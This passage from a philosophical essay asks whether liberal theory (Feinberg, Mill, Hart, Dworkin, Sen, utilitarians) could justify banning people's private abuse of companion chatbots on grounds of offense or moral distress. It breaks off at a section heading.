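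Cohen-Almagor thinks the courts failed the survivors, and argues that profound offense can sometimes justify limits on speech, but only under demanding conditions. The speech must undermine the dignity of a person or group, and the offense must be so severe that it is morally on a par with physical harm. He also considers whether the targets could avoid the speech and whether the speaker meant to hurt them. He would sometimes restrict speech that its targets could avoid, as long as they knew about it. But he always has a target in mind, and someone who insults a chatbot in private isn't addressing any person or group. His argument therefore gives little support to a ban on private chatbot abuse, even though he wants the law to protect people from offense far more than it does.

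### The dilemma

Feinberg's reply to people who would punish unwitnessed conduct comes on page 68 of *Offense to Others*, and MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces its opening. He has in mind acts that harm no one and that nobody sees, but that "offend in their very description". Anyone who wants to punish such acts must either rely on the offense principle or make a "(tacit) appeal to the illiberal principle of legal moralism". Together with the reasons that Brubaker reports, the argument runs roughly as follows:

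1. A ban on harmless, unwitnessed conduct must appeal either to the offense people feel or to the wrongness of the conduct.
2. People who take profound offense at such conduct do so because they think it is wrong.
3. The conduct violates nobody's rights.
4. Once people see that it violates nobody's rights, their offense loses most of its force and can't outweigh the actor's liberty.
5. Banning the conduct because it is wrong, when it neither harms nor directly offends anyone, is legal moralism.
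6. Liberals reject legal moralism.
7. Therefore a liberal can't support the ban.

Feinberg needs some argument of this kind because offense at bare knowledge could otherwise justify banning almost any private act, as Hart also feared. The word "profound" increases that risk because it suggests that this offense should count for more than a nuisance does.

One could argue for banning chatbot abuse on two grounds, that the user does something contemptible and that people are upset by it. For Feinberg, the two together are no stronger than the offense alone, because he gives the wrongness of a harmless act no weight as a reason for a criminal law. The offense must therefore outweigh the user's liberty by itself. Jones, who wants a criminal law against desecrating corpses, likewise holds that disrespect for the dead and their families, even combined with profound offense, isn't enough without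 harm to the living.

Suppose a woman reads about the Replika user and can't stop thinking about him, and the company that runs the app offers to keep all such stories from her. This would spare her further distress, but she would probably think the company had missed the point, because the man would still be doing it. The critics of the "AI torture chamber" likewise demanded that the project stop. They objected to the conduct, as Feinberg's argument requires.

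Some people may find an article's description of the abuse sickening, as they would a description of surgery, without having any view on whether the abuse is wrong. Their offense is an ordinary unpleasant experience rather than profound offense in Feinberg's sense, and they would be content with a warning at the top of the article.

**Whether anyone's rights are at stake.** If the chatbot feels nothing, it presumably has no rights that the abuse could violate. A user who breaks Anthropic's terms may wrong Anthropic, but that gives only the company a complaint, not the public. A chatbot modeled on a real person might give that person a complaint too, but that case needs separate treatment. For an ordinary companion chatbot, Feinberg's premise seems to hold as long as the chatbot feels nothing.

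The most doubtful step is the claim that the offense will fade. According to Brubaker, Feinberg expects that once people recognize that an act violates no one's rights, they will see that it isn't truly wrongful, and their "moral fervor will seep out like air through a punctured inner tube". That may be true of people who stopped believing the chatbot was in pain. But Hawking condemned the users of the "torture chamber" without ever thinking its models were in pain. A person can believe that it is wrong to enjoy cruelty even when it has no victim. That objection doesn't depend on the chatbot having rights, so being told that it has none gives the person no reason to calm down.

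Feinberg could instead mean that the offense *should* count for less, whether or not people still feel it. But he also says the law shouldn't depend on whether people are reasonable to take offense. If a legislator may count unreasonable disgust felt on the bus, it is odd to discount offense felt at home because it rests on a moral mistake.

I think Feinberg's best answer would appeal to what people are asking for. A passenger on the bus wants to be free of a bad experience, and the law can help without deciding whether the disgust is reasonable. The woman who read about the Replika user wants the law to stop something she thinks is wrong, not to relieve her distress. Her distress shows how strongly she holds this view. Feinberg can therefore say that her complaint was a moral one all along, without having to predict that she will calm down.

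She does feel some distress, and the abuse has hardly any value, but two of Feinberg's other factors count against a little distress justifying a ban. Unlike the man on the train, the Replika user is already at home, so there is no less offensive place to send him. The magnitude of the offense also depends on how many people would feel it. The reaction to the "torture chamber" shows that some people feel strongly about such things, but Boyd shows that others hardly mind.

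The woman might accept all this and say that cruelty is wrong, that the man is being cruel, and that the law should forbid it even if it wrongs nobody. She would then be a legal moralist. The dilemma shows that she needs an argument for punishing immorality as such, which surveys of how upset people are can't replace, but it doesn't show that she is mistaken. Feinberg's word "tacit" reflects his suspicion that many people who talk about offense are relying on moralism without admitting it.

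### The widow and the neon sign

Feinberg allows two exceptions in which profound offense can support legal action even though the conduct happens out of sight. In the first, a widow learns that researchers have smashed her late husband's face in a scientific experiment. She thinks the experiment is wrong, as a stranger might, but she also has a complaint of her own because it was her husband. Jones calls this a "deep personal affront", which the bereaved person may feel almost as if someone had done it to her.

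Even here, Jones notes, Feinberg thinks a civil injunction, a court order for the researchers to stop, might work better than the criminal law. Jones prefers to treat severe cases as harm. Ordinary grief wouldn't be enough, but learning that someone has mutilated a loved one's body could cause a psychiatric injury, and the harm principle already covers injuries. On that view, the widow's case isn't really an exception to the rule about offense.

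It is hard to find anyone in the widow's position when the chatbot is an ordinary companion. The user's wife might be horrified to discover the chats, but her tie is to him, not to the chatbot. Another Replika user might love her own chatbot and hate the thought of someone degrading a similar one. But her own chatbot is unaffected, so she is closer to a stranger who reads about what was done to the corpse of somebody else's husband.

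The special tie can also cover many people if it includes group membership. In 2001 the conductor Daniel Barenboim wanted to perform Wagner at the Israel Festival. Wagner was an antisemite, and the Nazis had played his music at their ceremonies. Barenboim agreed that nobody should force survivors to listen, but asked what right they had to keep the music from other people. After survivors protested, the festival decided that the time wasn't right, and Barenboim agreed to play other composers. Cohen-Almagor writes that merely knowing an Israeli orchestra was playing Wagner would greatly offend survivors who weren't in the hall.

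Survivors of the Holocaust have an obvious personal connection to that music. The case of the Muhammad cartoons that a Danish newspaper printed in 2005 is less clear. Cohen-Almagor notes that they deeply offended many Muslims who had never read the paper. If a shared faith were enough for a special tie, a shared sex or nationality might be too, and eventually almost anyone could claim a personal complaint about almost anything. Jones draws the line much closer to the widow's case, separating people who were close to the deceased from a wider community that could include the whole human species. She finds the wider community's offense a dubious basis for a criminal law. Feinberg's exception needs a similar limit to keep it from covering everyone's offense.

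In Feinberg's second exception, the people involved advertise what they do. His example is a neon sign that offers cannibalism, bestiality and incest, with ticket prices and a discount for close relatives. The acts may take place indoors among willing adults, but passersby can't help reading the sign.

Much of the problem here is an ordinary nuisance to passersby, although this looks like an exception for profound offense. If the owner took the sign down, the nuisance would end, and the case for suppressing what happens inside would be as weak as before. Cohen-Almagor draws a different conclusion from a similar example, a neon advertisement for a "Cannibal Feast". He thinks many people would be offended by the mere thought that such a sign existed, even if they never walked past it, because it is an affront to human dignity. But his objection is to the sign, so it would support a ban on advertising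 more readily than a ban on the conduct.

A company that put up billboards inviting people to torment its chatbots would fall under this exception, and the obvious remedy would be to take the billboards down. A user who torments a chatbot in private and tells no one isn't advertising it, even if a reporter reveals to the public that such users exist. If press coverage counted as advertising, every private act would lose its protection as soon as a newspaper described it.

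### Brubaker's objections

Brubaker admired the book and wrote that nobody had analyzed offense with as much clarity and imagination. He thought the argument about profound offense worked for readers already committed to liberalism, but he doubted that it would persuade anyone else.

Brubaker's first objection uses Feinberg's own method of coherence against him. Suppose a reader is certain that the law should stop a man from mutilating corpses in private. Feinberg tells her that a liberal can't, "by definition", act on that feeling. Brubaker replies that she has a better reason to give up liberalism than to give up her conviction. She might change her mind if warned that, if the state may ban sex with corpses, perhaps it may also regulate what married couples do in bed. But Brubaker notes that Feinberg himself finds such slippery-slope arguments unconvincing.

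This is a good objection to the dilemma as a way of converting people. But its force depends on how firmly the reader holds the conviction that liberalism asks her to give up. Many people are as sure about the mistreatment of corpses as they are about anything in morals. Far fewer can be that sure that typing cruel things to software should be a crime. So a reader might give up liberalism because of the corpse case but see no reason to do so because of chatbot abuse.

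Feinberg could also say that Brubaker overstates what liberalism requires people to give up. *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (Feinberg, 1987) answers older critics of liberalism, not Brubaker, but several of its arguments apply to him. It distinguishes "grievance morality", the rules that protect people from treatment they could complain about on their own behalf, from the rest of morality. A liberal limits the criminal law to grievance morality but may believe in the rest as firmly as anyone else. The reader can therefore still believe, and say publicly, that it is wrong to abuse a corpse in secret. She has to give up only the view that this wrongness is enough to justify prosecuting someone.

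Many readers will still find that too much to give up. Feinberg adds that without an aggrieved victim, the evil of a harmless act is probably never serious enough to outweigh the loss of freedom. That is a judgment about how much liberty is worth, and the dilemma doesn't prove it. Brubaker recognized that the main defense of liberty was due in a later volume. Feinberg's last volume also made some concessions to moralism.

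Brubaker's second objection concerns punishment. In an earlier essay, *The Expressive Function of Punishment*, Feinberg asked how punishment differs from a tax, a license fee or compulsory medical treatment. All of these can be unpleasant, but only punishment expresses society's condemnation. According to Brubaker, Feinberg also thought that expressing condemnation helped to justify the unpleasantness.

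Brubaker asks what purpose condemnation serves if a criminal law may only prevent harm and offense. Sentencing a burglar can deter him and others, and perhaps reform him, without condemning anyone. Condemnation has a different audience, which includes thousands of people who never saw the burglary and lost nothing by it. Brubaker thinks its purpose must be to relieve the profound offense these people feel at knowing about the crime. This is the bare-knowledge offense that Feinberg's dilemma is supposed to deflate. Brubaker concludes that Feinberg must choose between his kind of liberalism and punishment as people have always understood it.

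Feinberg's 1987 paper contains most of an answer. He separates an institution's purpose from how it works. Football exists for exercise and entertainment, not to punish vice, but its referees treat a deliberate foul more severely than an accidental one because anything else would be unfair. Criminal law is likewise a "moral machine" that stamps a stigma on the people it convicts. The liberal accepts this and holds that only people who violate the rights of others should go into the machine. A burglar deserves condemnation because he wronged the person whose house he robbed. The court condemns him for that reason, even though doing so may also relieve his neighbors.

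The same limit applies to sentencing. Feinberg imagines two jaywalkers, one hurrying to the dentist and the other following a beautiful woman to keep ogling her from a discreet distance. A judge may not sentence the second man more heavily for his lustful thoughts, because the law couldn't have punished those thoughts on their own. By the same reasoning, a judge who fines the man on the train for shouting couldn't raise the fine after learning that he also degrades a chatbot at home.

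This explains how a liberal law can condemn people without enforcing morality in general. It doesn't fully explain why a liberal should want the law to condemn people if penalties without condemnation would deter them just as well. Brubaker's objection therefore still has some force against Feinberg's theory of punishment, but it gives much less support to a ban on private chatbot abuse. Courts may condemn burglars partly to satisfy the public, but those burglars have wronged someone. It doesn't follow that the public's feelings can justify convicting a person who has wronged nobody.

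The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought the criminal law should give an outlet to the hatred that healthy minds feel toward monstrous acts, including acts without a victim. Many people with similar views also describe punishment as getting even with wrongdoers. Feinberg counters by asking who is getting even when an act has wronged nobody. A burglar's victim can want to get even, and it seems unfair that the burglar should prosper while she is poorer. If the chatbot feels nothing, nobody has suffered a loss that punishing the Replika user could balance.

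A moralist could answer that making the wrongdoer suffer is the fitting response to cruelty, even when there is no victim. Feinberg doesn't call this incoherent, but he doubts that many people would find it obvious once they pictured the harmless wrongdoer and the pain they proposed to add. The moralist could also defend the ban as a deterrent instead of as retribution. She would then avoid Feinberg's question about retribution, but she would still have to explain why the law should deter private cruelty to a machine.

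## Whether distress at other people's wrongdoing counts

The woman who read about the Replika user may have a moral complaint, as Feinberg's dilemma suggests, but she is also losing sleep. A defender of the ban can leave aside whether the man did anything wrong and ask only that the lost sleep should count. Her suffering is a case of moral distress, which means distress that a person feels only because he or she believes that someone else's conduct is wrong. The best argument for counting it runs as follows:

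1. Moral distress is real suffering.
2. Under the offense principle, offense counts even when it is unreasonable.
3. Knowing about an act can distress people as much as seeing it does.
4. The law should give equal distress equal weight, whatever its cause.
5. Therefore distress at private chatbot abuse counts toward a ban, just as the disgust of the passengers on Feinberg's bus counts toward a rule against sex on buses.

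The conclusion doesn't follow without the claim about equal weight, which is easy to overlook. The conclusion is also fairly modest. It is only that the distress counts, which leaves open whether it counts enough to justify a ban.

### How bad the distress can be

Moral distress hurts. The philosopher C.L. Ten collects several examples in *The Traditional Interpretation*, a chapter on Mill available on The Victorian Web. Robert Paul Wolff, a critic of Mill, thought that a devout Calvinist might suffer as much from having a Catholic in the community as from a punch in the face. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, imagined a majority that abhors certain religious or sexual practices so intensely that the mere thought of them going on out of sight arouses anger and hatred.

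Such people may well suffer more than a bus passenger who sees something disgusting and gets off at the next stop. Whether many people feel this way about chatbot abuse is a separate question. Someone who reads one article about it and disapproves has suffered much less than a passenger stuck beside the mourners with their hammers.

Ten also supposes that some strict Sabbatarians, who believe that Sunday is sacred, are so distressed by Sunday entertainments that they become physically ill. Drawing on Feinberg, Ten considers the reply that the real cause is their extreme sensitivity, since most people with the same beliefs stay well. Ten answers that the entertainments still contribute to the illness. The case for a ban depends on whether it is the least burdensome way to prevent the illness, and it may be much easier to shield a sensitive person from the news or help him face it calmly. Even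 if neither worked, a utilitarian could think it better for one person to be ill than for the state to forbid everything that offends him.

The claim about unreasonable offense describes Feinberg's view correctly, but his reason for holding that view is a problem for the argument. According to Simester and von Hirsch, he disregards people's reasons for being offended mainly because people find it hard to explain their disgust. When they do explain it, they tend to appeal to conventional morality, which he doesn't consider a proper ground for state intervention. So he ignores their reasons partly to keep moral disapproval out of the law, and it would be odd to use the same rule to bring in distress that consists only of moral disapproval.

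### Mill's exclusion

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes people who regard any conduct they find distasteful as an injury to themselves. He sees "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offense at his holding it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it.

The comparison with the purse assumes that the Replika user has a right to abuse his chatbot, as the owner has a right to his purse, and the defender of the ban disputes this. Mill's example of a mostly Muslim society that bans pork is more persuasive. The majority there finds eating pork revolting and sincerely believes that God abhors it. Mill thinks the only tenable objection to banning pork is that people's personal tastes are none of the public's business.

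The woman could reply that degrading a chatbot is cruel and eating pork isn't, though a vegetarian might dispute the claim about pork. But the distress could be equally strong in both cases, so she would be relying on a difference in the conduct. She would have to defend her ban by arguing that degrading a chatbot is cruel, and the amount of distress would no longer matter.

Ten reads Mill as ruling out certain reasons for interference, not as putting any area of private life entirely beyond the law. Mill would not punish a man merely for being drunk, but he would punish a soldier for being drunk on duty. Similarly, he could accept a law against chatbot abuse if the abuse led users to attack people, but he would not count public dislike of the abuse as a further reason for the law.

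On Ten's reading of Mill, public disgust adds nothing to a weak case about harm, however much of it there is. This matters here because the evidence that abusing chatbots makes people crueler is thin, and a legislator might think that public disgust makes up for it. Ten thinks the debate over pornography has gone wrong in this way. The evidence doesn't seem to show that pornography causes crime, so people who want to ban it are tempted to fall back on their repugnance.

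In *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a companion chapter on The Victorian Web, Ten distinguishes Mill's position, that moral distress is no harm at all and so there is nothing to weigh, from the view that it is a slight harm which the benefits of liberty always outweigh. If it were a slight harm, the distress of enough people might eventually outweigh those benefits.

J.C. Rees, another interpreter of Mill, tried to explain why moral distress isn't harm by arguing that Mill cared only about effects on people's interests, and that a society's standards help settle what counts as an interest. On this view, many things can upset an oversensitive person without affecting his interests. Ten replies that this lets the majority decide, when Mill feared the majority's tyranny. If most people came to believe that everyone has an interest in living in a society without cruelty to machines, Rees's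 test would require protecting that interest.

Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, approaches the question through Mill's reasons for valuing liberty, arguing that analyzing the concept of harm won't settle it. Mill thought that society progresses when people confront views and ways of life that shatter their complacency. Waldron concludes that Mill must have regarded moral distress as a positive good, which society has no reason to prevent. He thinks this conflicts with Mill's utilitarianism only if that is read crudely, as concerned only with pleasure and pain.

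Waldron's argument fits some kinds of private conduct better than others. An unconventional household may lead its neighbors to wonder whether their own way of living is the only decent one. The Replika user isn't recommending a way of life, and he asked the reporter not to name him. Still, reports of chatbot abuse have at least started an argument about whether cruelty needs a victim. Distress that leads only to bitterness is a harder problem for Waldron's reading. It doesn't contribute to progress, so Mill would need some other reason to ignore it. Ten's reading avoids this problem because it excludes moral distress whatever its effects.

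### Hart's line and Conway's objection

Hart was willing to let the law protect people from offensive sights. According to The New York Review of Books, he used "indecency" to mean only public acts that give public offense. Bigamy could count as indecency, but homosexual acts between consenting adults in private could not.

In *Law, Liberty, and Morality*, Hart argued against a right to be protected from the distress of merely knowing that others do things one thinks wrong. If people had that right, any serious objection to someone's conduct would be a ground for punishing it, and people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minds. That freedom would be worth very little, since hardly anyone tries to stop such things anyway.

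This is a strong argument against a right to protection. But the defender of the ban can make the weaker claim that the distress should have some weight. A society could accept this claim and still leave people free to do many things that a few others mind a little. That freedom would be less secure if more people objected, or if they objected more strongly.

Conway (1974), in *Law, Liberty and Indecency*, argues that Hart can't count distress at seeing indecency while ignoring distress at knowing about immorality. If a person who can't bear the knowledge is the victim of his own psyche, Conway says, the same could be said of a person who can't bear the sight of a naked stranger. He cites the philosopher John Wilson, who compared indecent exposure to wearing pink shoes or having blue hair. People would tell anyone bothered by blue hair to look the other way, and Wilson thought it significant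 that they aren't prepared to say this about nudity.

Conway is trying to show that Hart is wrong, not that the law should punish private immorality. He is inclined to think that even an "extreme libertarian" could deal with problems such as industrial smells and a neighbor who practices the trumpet at three in the morning. His objection therefore doesn't specifically support a ban on chatbot abuse. A reader who accepts it could be consistent by holding that the law should leave both the couple on the bus and the Replika user alone.

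Hart's best defense is that a ban on public indecency leaves people free to do the same thing in private. Conway doubts that Hart attached much importance to this, but says he can't see what other morally relevant reason Hart could have had. It is a fairly good reason, because a rule that protects people from knowing about an act leaves nowhere to do it. Preventing two kinds of distress may therefore require very different restrictions on freedom, even if they feel the same. But on this defense, liberty merely outweighs distress at bare knowledge, so the distress still counts. The defense also works badly for conduct that has to be public, such as a protest march.

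Offense at a sight also differs from moral distress in a way that doesn't depend on how much freedom a ban would take away. Hart observed that sex between husband and wife isn't immoral, though it is indecent in public. Passengers can therefore object to seeing it without thinking the act wrong, whereas a person who feels moral distress must think the act wrong. Her complaint is a moral one, as in Feinberg's dilemma, and the strength of her feeling is poor evidence that she is right.

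### One user and a hundred thousand strangers

Utilitarians judge a policy by how much happiness it produces, counting everyone's happiness equally. Jeremy Bentham thought of this as a calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, the quantities that matter most are how intense each pleasure or pain is, how long it lasts, and how many people it reaches.

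Suppose, with invented figures, that a man abuses his chatbot for 200 hours a year. If a ban stopped him, each lost hour would be as bad for him as anything could be, which scores 10. Without a ban, 100,000 strangers each spend one hour a year in mild distress about him, which scores 1.

| | Intensity | Hours per year | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's loss under a ban | 10 | 200 | 1 | 2,000 |
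| The strangers' distress without a ban | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the ban would end the strangers' distress, its benefit would be 50 times the man's loss, and 2,001 strangers would have been enough to outweigh that loss. The benefit would still be greater if he did nothing else for 16 waking hours a day, all year, because he would lose 10 × 5,840, or 58,400, which is less than the strangers' 100,000. Yet none of the strangers has suffered more than an hour of mild unhappiness.

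Cruelty is not a factor in the calculation, so the law would also have to stop the man if he spent those hours praying to an unpopular god and the same number of people minded just as much.

The result changes if the abuse is common. Suppose that 500 people do it and that the 100,000 strangers feel no worse about 500 users than about one. A ban would then cause the users a total loss of 1,000,000, ten times what the strangers would gain. The two sides are equal at 50 users. On these assumptions, the calculation supports banning a vice only when it is rare, although people with rare tastes most need protection from the majority.

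Feinberg's balancing test depends partly on how many people would be offended, although it has no such units. Simester and von Hirsch observe that his case for intervention can at first seem to rest on outcomes and numbers. Unless he excludes some kinds of offense, a large enough offended public could outweigh almost anyone.

Even Devlin, who wanted the law to protect a shared morality, considered how widespread and intense people's feelings were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he thought moral feeling around 1960 was strong enough to put cruelty to animals beyond toleration, but not consensual homosexual sex. Under his test, the answer about homosexuality could have changed if public opinion had hardened.

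Some utilitarians have tried to protect liberty without ignoring anyone's distress. Rolf Sartorius argued that an absolute rule against a kind of act can be the best policy when most acts of that kind do more harm than good and nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions. If interference with private conduct is like this, a utilitarian should forbid it altogether. Sartorius counted moral distress among the relevant facts but thought it would make little difference. Ten thinks he may have underestimated how deeply people feel such distress.

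Stephen, the Victorian judge who wanted the law to give hatred an outlet, began from similar premises and reached the opposite conclusion. He followed Bentham in valuing even the pleasure people take in the suffering of those they hate, so on his view the public's satisfaction at seeing an offender punished also counts. A defender of the ban on chatbot abuse should hesitate to rely on this argument, because it also counts the user's enjoyment of his own cruelty at full value.

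The British philosopher Richard Wollheim tried to show that utilitarians can leave moral distress out of their calculations entirely. If they counted it, he argued, an act could become wrong simply because enough people felt strongly that it was wrong, which he considered absurd. He concluded that utilitarians must add up the pleasures and pains as if nobody had yet formed a moral view of the act.

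Ten replies convincingly that even if people's distress can't make an act wrong, it can still bear on whether to prohibit the act, because passing a law is a separate act with its own consequences. The woman can therefore argue that a ban would leave people less upset, without claiming that the Replika user acts wrongly because he upsets her. If suffering is what matters, a utilitarian has no obvious reason to ignore hers.

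Wollheim's rule would count immediate disgust, because it doesn't depend on a belief that the act is wrong. The distress of a reader who felt sick at a transcript and couldn't explain why would therefore count, while the distress of a reader with a carefully argued objection would not. Ten finds this strange. It is less strange if the second reader can still put her argument to the legislature, because she would lose only the extra weight that her distress might have given it.

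### Dworkin and external preferences

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a different limit on what enters the calculation. He argued that governments should count personal preferences, which concern what people have or do themselves, but not external preferences, which concern what others have or do. On this view, if more people want a sports stadium than an opera house for their own enjoyment, that is a reason to build the stadium, but a majority's belief that homosexuality is immoral is no reason to prohibit it.

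The woman's wish never to read about the Replika user again is personal. Her wish that he stop is external, so under Dworkin's proposal it gives the state no reason to act.

Dworkin based his proposal on equality. Suppose some white people want scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. If the government counted that wish, the black patient's treatment would depend partly on other people's belief that he matters less. Dworkin thought this would violate a right to equal concern and respect, and that nobody should lose liberty because others have a low opinion of him.

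He also argued that counting external preferences leads to double counting. If people who never swim support a new pool because they approve of swimming, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference in addition to his own. Ten, citing Hart and Joseph Raz, replies that these are two preferences and each counts once.

Dworkin's rule excludes generous wishes along with hostile ones. Ten imagines parents who would like a theater for themselves but want, much more strongly, a pool for their children. Dworkin would count their wish for the theater and ignore their stronger wish for the pool, which seems unfair to them. Ten concludes that counting some external preferences is unfair because of what they are for, not because they are external. On this view, excluding the racists' wish doesn't settle whether to exclude the woman's. She may despise the Replika user, but she objects to how he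 behaves and needn't think that his happiness counts for less than anyone else's.

The woman can also say that she is asking others to count only her sleepless nights, not her wish about the man's conduct. Her wish to sleep is as personal as a wish to swim. To exclude her distress, Dworkin would have to exclude any distress caused by an external preference, along with the preference itself. That seems reasonable, since a racist could otherwise get his wish counted by becoming upset about it. But the reason for excluding the distress is fairness to the person whose liberty is at stake. Ten makes the same point about Dworkin's whole proposal, which rests on a right to equal concern and respect that a utilitarian doesn't have to accept.

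### Lewd and Prude

Meddlesome preferences can cause trouble even when nobody adds up pleasures and pains. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen illustrates personal liberty with the choice between sleeping on one's back and on one's belly. He says society should leave this to the sleeper even if a "nosey" majority has a preference. He then proves that even a very weak form of this idea can conflict with another principle that seems hard to deny.

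Sen's theorem is about rules that combine people's rankings of outcomes into one ranking for society. He wanted such a rule to meet three conditions. It should work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too, which economists call the Pareto principle. And at least two people should each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes. Sen showed that any rule that meets all three conditions will sometimes produce a circular ranking, such as one that puts A above B, B above C, and C above A.

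His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of the sexually explicit novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Their preferences, as Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets them out, are:

- Lewd: Prude reads it > Lewd reads it > no one reads it
- Prude: no one reads it > Prude reads it > Lewd reads it

Lewd would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it but, according to the retelling in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), thinks it less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. Society's ranking then follows in three steps:

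1. Whether Lewd reads the book or no one does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "no one reads it".
2. Whether Prude reads the book or no one does is Prude's business. He prefers that no one read it, so "no one reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher.

As a result, society prefers Lewd reading the book to no one reading it, no one reading it to Prude reading it, and Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. According to Econlib, these preferences form a cycle, so whichever outcome society chooses, it prefers another. If each man cared only about his own reading, the cycle would disappear and Lewd would get the book.

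Liberals have suggested several ways out. One is for Lewd to agree to leave the book alone if Prude reads it, a deal that can be seen as a use of their liberty. Another is to apply the Pareto principle to the choice of a code of rights, then let people exercise those rights as they please. Some hoped the conflict would ease if the description of rights included people's different perspectives on the same events. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved a more general version of Sen's theorem in which the conflict can still arise.

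Sen's theorem counts against a ban on chatbot abuse less directly than it may seem to, because the cycle arises only when each person wants to control the other's choice, as Lewd and Prude each want to control what the other reads. The Replika user, as far as anyone knows, doesn't want to make the woman abuse a chatbot. He wants to continue and she wants him to stop, so there is no outcome they both prefer that a liberal would have to reject.

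For the same reason, the Pareto principle can't support a ban that the user himself opposes. To override him, the woman needs a principle that weighs her distress against his loss, which again means adding up everyone's feelings. The theorem also doesn't show that liberty must take priority when principles conflict. A person who cared little about liberty could accept Sen's proof and give up the condition that protects liberty.

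### If offense is a form of harm

One could also treat the distress as a harm under the harm principle. Petersen (2016), in *No Offense! On the Offense Principle and Some New Challenges*, argues that offense falls under that principle unless one accepts a rather special and implausible theory of well-being.

If harming a person means making her worse off, whether offense harms her depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think a life goes better the more pleasant it feels, so any unpleasant state makes it worse. Desire theorists think it goes better the more a person gets what she wants, and nearly everyone wants to avoid disgust and shock. Objective list theorists think some things, such as health or friendship, are good for people whatever they feel or want. Only a list on which unpleasant feelings make no difference in themselves would keep offense separate from harm.

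Feinberg can reply that by harm he means a setback to interests, not just any loss of well-being. But he concedes, as Petersen notes, that unpleasant experiences can get in the way of people's interests if the experiences are intense, prolonged or frequent enough, or come at a bad moment. If the woman's distress kept her from working for months, it could count as harm under Feinberg's definition.

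Even if the distress counts as harm, that wouldn't justify a ban, because the harm would also have to be wrongful. Petersen thinks Feinberg takes this requirement more seriously than Simester and von Hirsch allow. On Feinberg's account, as Petersen describes it, profound offense is an affront to a moral sensibility, and people have no right to be free from such affronts. If that is correct, the user hasn't wronged the woman, however badly she feels.

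R.M. Hare, a British utilitarian, defined harm much more widely, as the frustration of any desire. Ten points out that a Jew who goes about his daily business would then be harming a fanatical Nazi who wants him dead. Hare accepted that if the fanatic's desire were stronger than the desires of all the Jews together, it ought to prevail, but he didn't believe this would happen in real life. Ten is less confident that it wouldn't happen in milder cases, where a prejudiced majority wants to deport a minority or take away some of its rights.

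On Hare's definition, conduct can harm people who don't know about it. If a woman wants no one anywhere to abuse a chatbot, each act of abuse frustrates her desire and so harms her, even if she never hears of it. Private abuse would then harm everyone who would have objected to it. The case for a ban would no longer need bare-knowledge offense, but it would imply that millions of people can be harmed without any effect on their lives that they could notice. A classical utilitarian avoids that implication because she counts only felt frustration.

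### Whose distress, and whose theory

For a liberal, the argument fails at the claim that equal distress deserves equal weight whatever its cause. Mill gives moral distress no weight as a reason for interference, and Dworkin excludes it for the sake of equality. Hart denies that it can ground a right, because too little liberty would be left. But all three value liberty or equality for more than its effect on total happiness. A classical utilitarian who values them only for that effect can accept the whole argument, and nothing in Mill or Hart shows that she is inconsistent. She then has to accept that the same reasoning could support a ban on pork or an unpopular form of worship if enough people were distressed by it.

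She would also have trouble explaining why anyone should be distressed. Ten observes something irrational in a utilitarian who knows that an act causes no suffering apart from people's disapproval but is still upset because she thinks it wrong. Most people who feel moral distress about such acts aren't utilitarians. The woman who read about the Replika user probably thinks that his cruelty would be just as wrong if nobody had ever found out. If so, she rejects utilitarianism, the theory that counts her distress but gives no weight to the cruelty itself.

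## Offense as a wrong to particular people

The woman who read about the Replika user thinks his cruelty is wrong, but she hasn't yet said that it wrongs *her*. If it did, she would have a complaint of her own. She could ask for a ban without adding up everyone's distress or asking the state to punish immorality as such. Simester and von Hirsch try to rebuild the offense principle on complaints of this kind.

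### Why dislike is not enough

In one of their examples, a stranger walks by in a Day-Glo orange tie, and another man can't bear the sight of it. He can say that such ties get on his nerves, or that nobody wears them, but neither remark shows that the stranger has done anything wrong. Even if he disliked the tie no more than he does now, he would have a further reason to object if the stranger had worn it to his birthday party knowing how much he hated the color, or if the two of them were stuck on a submarine for three months.

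Feinberg's test doesn't require such a reason, so its result depends almost entirely on how he weighs the other factors. Simester and von Hirsch give the example of begging. If enough people came to find beggars irritating enough, the test could support punishing begging, even though beggars have few other ways to get money. Simester and von Hirsch argue that Feinberg avoids moralism by ignoring people's reasons for being offended, but in doing so risks "aesthetic majoritarianism", in which the majority's tastes become law. A ban on chatbot abuse would have the same weakness if its justification depended on how many people are disgusted.

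They also argue that because punishment condemns an offender, the state has to be able to say what he did wrong, and that it can't do so by saying that many people dislike what he did.

Feinberg criticized Devlin for enforcing conventional morality, but Baker (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Critically Objective Criminal Law*, thinks Feinberg's offense principle rests on conventional morality too, because Feinberg never explains why offending people is wrong in itself. Baker mentions nudity in ancient art and modern films as a sign that people haven't always thought exposure bad.

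One could raise the same doubt about any wrong that depends on manners. In England, for example, people may bare their legs in public but not their genitals. Simester and von Hirsch answer that this convention marks where private life begins. A man who exposes himself to a stranger wrongs her by showing no respect for the terms on which she deals with other people, rather than by breaking the convention itself. Some conventions are too unjust for a breach of them to wrong anyone. If people in Alabama still had a rule against physical contact between races in public, an interracial couple holding hands in a park might upset many people there but would wrong nobody.

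Baker would keep Feinberg's criteria but give up the claim that they are correct for every culture. He would base criminal laws on a society's long-held and widely shared understandings of wrongdoing. This gives a ban on private chatbot abuse little support so far. People have long agreed that it is wrong to torture a child, but they have had companion chatbots for only a few years and still disagree about whether being mean to one matters at all.

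### Insult, exposure and the missing audience

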